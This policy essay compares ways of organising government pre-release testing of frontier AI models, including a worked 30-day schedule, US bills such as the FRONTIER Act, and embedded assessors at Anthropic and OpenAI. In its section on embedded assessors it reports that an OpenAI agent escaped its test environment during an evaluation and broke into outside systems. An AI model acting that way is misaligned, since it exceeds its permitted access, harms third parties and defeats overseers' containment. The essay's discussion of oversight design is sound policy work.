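A network needs one director who combines the agencies' findings on hacking and biology and answers for the result. UK AISI's quick recovery from the August incident suggests how much a single management can help. But the other agencies lose influence and may send weaker staff in response. A single director is also easy to remove, as happened at the US center in April 2026. Having a director doesn't guarantee good tests either, since the American radiation detector office had one and still tested poorly.

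The director can act quickly only if the members have delegated authority in advance, for example over the start date, the order of tests and small changes to the plan. FedRAMP sped up after senior officials stopped approving each cloud service, though that was probably not the only reason. Negotiating such a delegation can take months. It also gives the director little power over a member that nobody can replace, such as a laboratory that employs the only qualified graders.

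A fixed deadline can keep one slow reviewer from holding up the work. For example, work could go ahead if an agency hasn't objected within three working days. CFIUS has legal deadlines, but it doesn't treat silence as consent. An official who had no time to read a plan hasn't really agreed to it, and a deadline can push testers towards the answer everyone expects. Releasing classified information should therefore always require explicit approval, and testers must be free to report at the deadline that they don't know.

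Agencies will probably give up a veto more readily if they can record their dissent, as members of the EU's medicines committee can. Writing a dissent takes little effort, but a developer that dislikes a finding will quote the dissent against it. Officials who foresee this may weaken the finding until every agency can sign it, which would in effect give each agency a veto again.

### People, money and machines

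Permanent testers should do most of the testing, with secondees adding knowledge that only their home agencies have. Comparing the US center's testing record with J-AISI's suggests that a core staff matters, though the two also differed in money and access. Good elicitation specialists are expensive, and a cyber agency that is also short of them will see the network as a rival employer.

A ring-fenced budget is money that the members can't divert to their other work. It lets the network pay for experts' time, as the European Medicines Agency does, so that a laboratory can lend a biologist without hurting its own projects. Some of the money will sit unused in quiet months. A hostile minister can also easily find and cut a separate budget line, whereas a few testers funded from a large agency's budget might survive.

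Before a model arrives, the agencies should sign agreements on who may see its outputs, what seconded staff may tell their home agencies and which security clearance each job requires. J-AISI blames some of its slowness on its members' differing information rules. Legal work and security checks take months, and the network pays for them even if no developer offers a model. The agreements also become outdated, and one written for chatbots may not settle who is responsible when an agent reaches a real company's computers during a test.

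With one secure test environment, the developer has fewer copies of its model to worry about, and differences in hosting can't distort the results. But a single fault can stop all testing, as it nearly did in Britain in August 2026. The Congressional Research Service also warned that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A small reserve site with a different setup would protect against a fault, but the network would then have two sites to guard.

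### Keeping the findings honest

The people who set a danger threshold shouldn't also decide whether a model has reached it. They could change the threshold to get the result they want, or repeat their own mistake without noticing. The radiation detector office had a similar conflict of interest. Separating the jobs takes a second team and a handover between the two. But few people understand hacking well enough to set a threshold, and most of them may work for the agency that does the testing. So one agency could write down the threshold before it sees the model, and another could check the scoring afterwards.

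A legal duty to publish makes embarrassing findings harder to suppress. Without one, American officials could order the US center not to publish its reports. Publication takes staff time, may make developers less willing to share models, and can help attackers if the report is too detailed. To limit these problems, the duty could cover only the date of the test, the main conclusion and any dissent, with a delay of perhaps 90 days. A government could still suppress a finding by classifying the conclusion.

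### The same 30-day test under two kinds of management

Suppose a developer lends a government an unreleased model for 30 days to test whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. Five agencies share the work: an AI testing body, a cyber agency, a biodefence laboratory, a health institute and an industry ministry. They could decide everything jointly, or the testing body could lead with authority that the others delegated to it in advance.

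The schedule rests on these invented assumptions:

- Day 1 is a Monday and nobody works at weekends, which leaves 22 working days.
- Whenever all five agencies check a document, they do so at the same time and take three working days. None refuses outright.
- Under shared governance, the agencies first see the test plan on day 1. Two of them ask for contradictory changes, which forces a second round.
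- Under the lead agency, the members approved a standing plan months ago, and the director needs one day to fit it to the model.
- The biology test takes six rounds of prompting and expert grading, at half a day each.
- Under shared governance, the biology expert works at the laboratory, and a classified transfer adds one working day to each round. Under the lead agency, the expert is on loan and sits with the testers.
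- Both versions have the same number of staff, the same computing power and the same access to the model.

| Step | Shared governance | Lead agency with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the test plan | Days 1–8 | Day 1 |
| Load the model and check the setup | Days 9–10 | Days 2–3 |
| Run automated tests | Days 11–15 | Days 4–8 |
| Attack a simulated network | Days 16–22 | Days 9–15 |
| Test and grade biology answers | Days 16–26 | Days 9–11 |
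| Write the report | Days 29–30 | Days 16–17 |
| All five agencies check the report | Days 31–33 | Days 18–22 |

The shared network finishes on day 33, three working days too late. The lead agency finishes on day 22, with six working days left. Its testers could use that time to repeat the most worrying result, or to retest the model after the developer repairs a safeguard. They still couldn't fit in a human uplift study that takes several weeks.

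The lead agency saves nine working days, five from approving the plan in advance and four from having the biology expert in the room. The biology test becomes six days shorter, but the end date moves up by only four because the cyber test then takes longest.

Neither saving strictly requires a lead agency. The shared network would finish on day 26 if it had approved a standing plan beforehand, or on day 29 if it had only borrowed the expert. A lead agency with neither the plan nor the expert would finish on the same day as the shared network. The advantage of a lead agency is that when two members ask for contradictory changes, it can choose between them.

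The result also depends heavily on how long each check takes. If each check took one working day instead of three, the shared network would finish on day 25, even with the second round on the plan. If the agencies also wanted a second three-day round on the report, the network would finish on day 38.

### Research centres as outside assessors

In a proposal that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu divides the work between outside assessors and federal agencies. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the tests under the June order, and federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers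 whose models they would assess. Liu would also have NIST publish the criteria by which companies qualify as "trusted partners" with early access to models.

Liu admits that an extra assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. In the example above, one more three-day check would move the lead agency's finish from day 22 to day 25, but the shared network is already late and has no time for it.

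The plan does less to make the assessors independent within government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays them for other work. A centre that found fault with the NSA's threshold would be criticising part of its main customer. A civilian sponsor such as the Energy Department would make the centre more independent of the NSA.

### A law for the US center

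Congress has never formally authorised the US center, as FedScoop noted, so its tasks depend largely on whoever runs the executive branch. In its blueprint of 2 June 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed, OpenAI proposed a stronger center together with federal rules that would override state AI laws. That would suit OpenAI, which would rather deal with the federal government than with fifty states.

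Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the bill would give the center a legal basis and funding. The center would also license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A mid-June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days.

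A law would make the center harder to abolish and probably easier to fund. It might not have protected the director who lost his job in April, because the Commerce Department would still choose the director under the draft. A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would protect directors better.

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told reporters that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, though his group generally supported the effort, according to ArcaMax. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI thought the draft fell short. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter". Although Roy's objection is unrelated to testing,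 it could still prevent the bill's testing provisions from passing.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names four more sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

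The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates setting standards from applying them. The under secretary would set minimum requirements, and licensed verifiers would judge the largest developers. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and could lose its licence if it lost that independence. But verifiers would assess a company's safety framework, monitoring and practices, which differs from testing each new model before launch. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July comes closer to that because it would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

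*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the new office will be "unprepared, underpowered" and have fewer resources than the center would have had under the June draft. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the first verifiers might not start until well after that. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group ARI welcomed the bill as an improvement but asked for critical changes.

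The bill is also weak on publication. Assessment reports sent to the under secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk (2026). This might make companies franker, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the under secretary had ignored a warning.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors into their offices. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broken into several outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such a test also misses weaknesses in a company's monitoring. Apollo does this kind of work and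 so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound and applies equally to a government tester with a 30-day window before release.

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors regulators place in large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access").

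OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The terms are tighter, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show:

| Assessor and company | Length | What the company can keep out of the report |
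|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff get access and decides whether to grant more, though Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Only a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report. A law could require OpenAI to give the complete report to a government tester as well.

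OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded the programme did not keep that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scope and to the lack of access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

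Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's access doesn't make it one, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. The comparison with banks fails on the last point, because a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, supports part of this criticism. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a broader right than it had described in October. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that the redactions mattered. Telling readers this is a useful way to record dissent, and agencies in a government network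 could have the same right.

The work was also slow by the standards of a pre-release test. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Doing the same work in 30 days would take more than six people, if they could divide it neatly. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a question that requires interviews and internal records as well as tests.

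METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but takes free access and computing from the companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Other evaluators will have more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's minimum averages $200 million a year, 20 times the US center's latest known allocation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence deserves at least as much scrutiny as METR's.

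Assessors inside a company could save a government network some searching by telling it on day 1 which behaviour had worried them during training. They can't replace the network, because they lack the classified knowledge needed to grade the most dangerous answers.

### When a network should advise instead of decide

A network can settle factual questions by itself, such as whether a model broke into a simulated company and how many attempts it needed. If the agencies wrote down a threshold in advance, they can also report that the model has crossed it.

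Somebody who answers to voters, or to an elected government, has to decide whether a model should go on sale. The FRONTIER Act treats risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A cyber range cannot measure whether they do, and a weapons laboratory has no mandate to weigh a possible attack against cheaper medicines.

When member agencies have seen different secret evidence, they should also send their separate findings to one official with permission to read them all, rather than issue a joint verdict. Suppose the cyber agency knows of an unpublished weakness in power stations and rates a model as dangerous, while three other agencies, whose staff may not see that evidence, rate it as safe. A vote would wrongly rate the model as safe, three to one, and a compromise of "moderate risk" would match no agency's findings.

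That official needs the power to act. BillTrack50 reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without such an official behind the network, a developer could launch a model after the network had said it must not launch, and developers would then take the network's next warning less seriously.

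The drawback is that one official can ignore good advice, and a Commerce Secretary might want to, because the department promotes American business. The law could require the secretary to answer the advice in writing within five working days, and require both to be published after a delay, with secrets removed. The secretary could still overrule the testers, but would have to give reasons.
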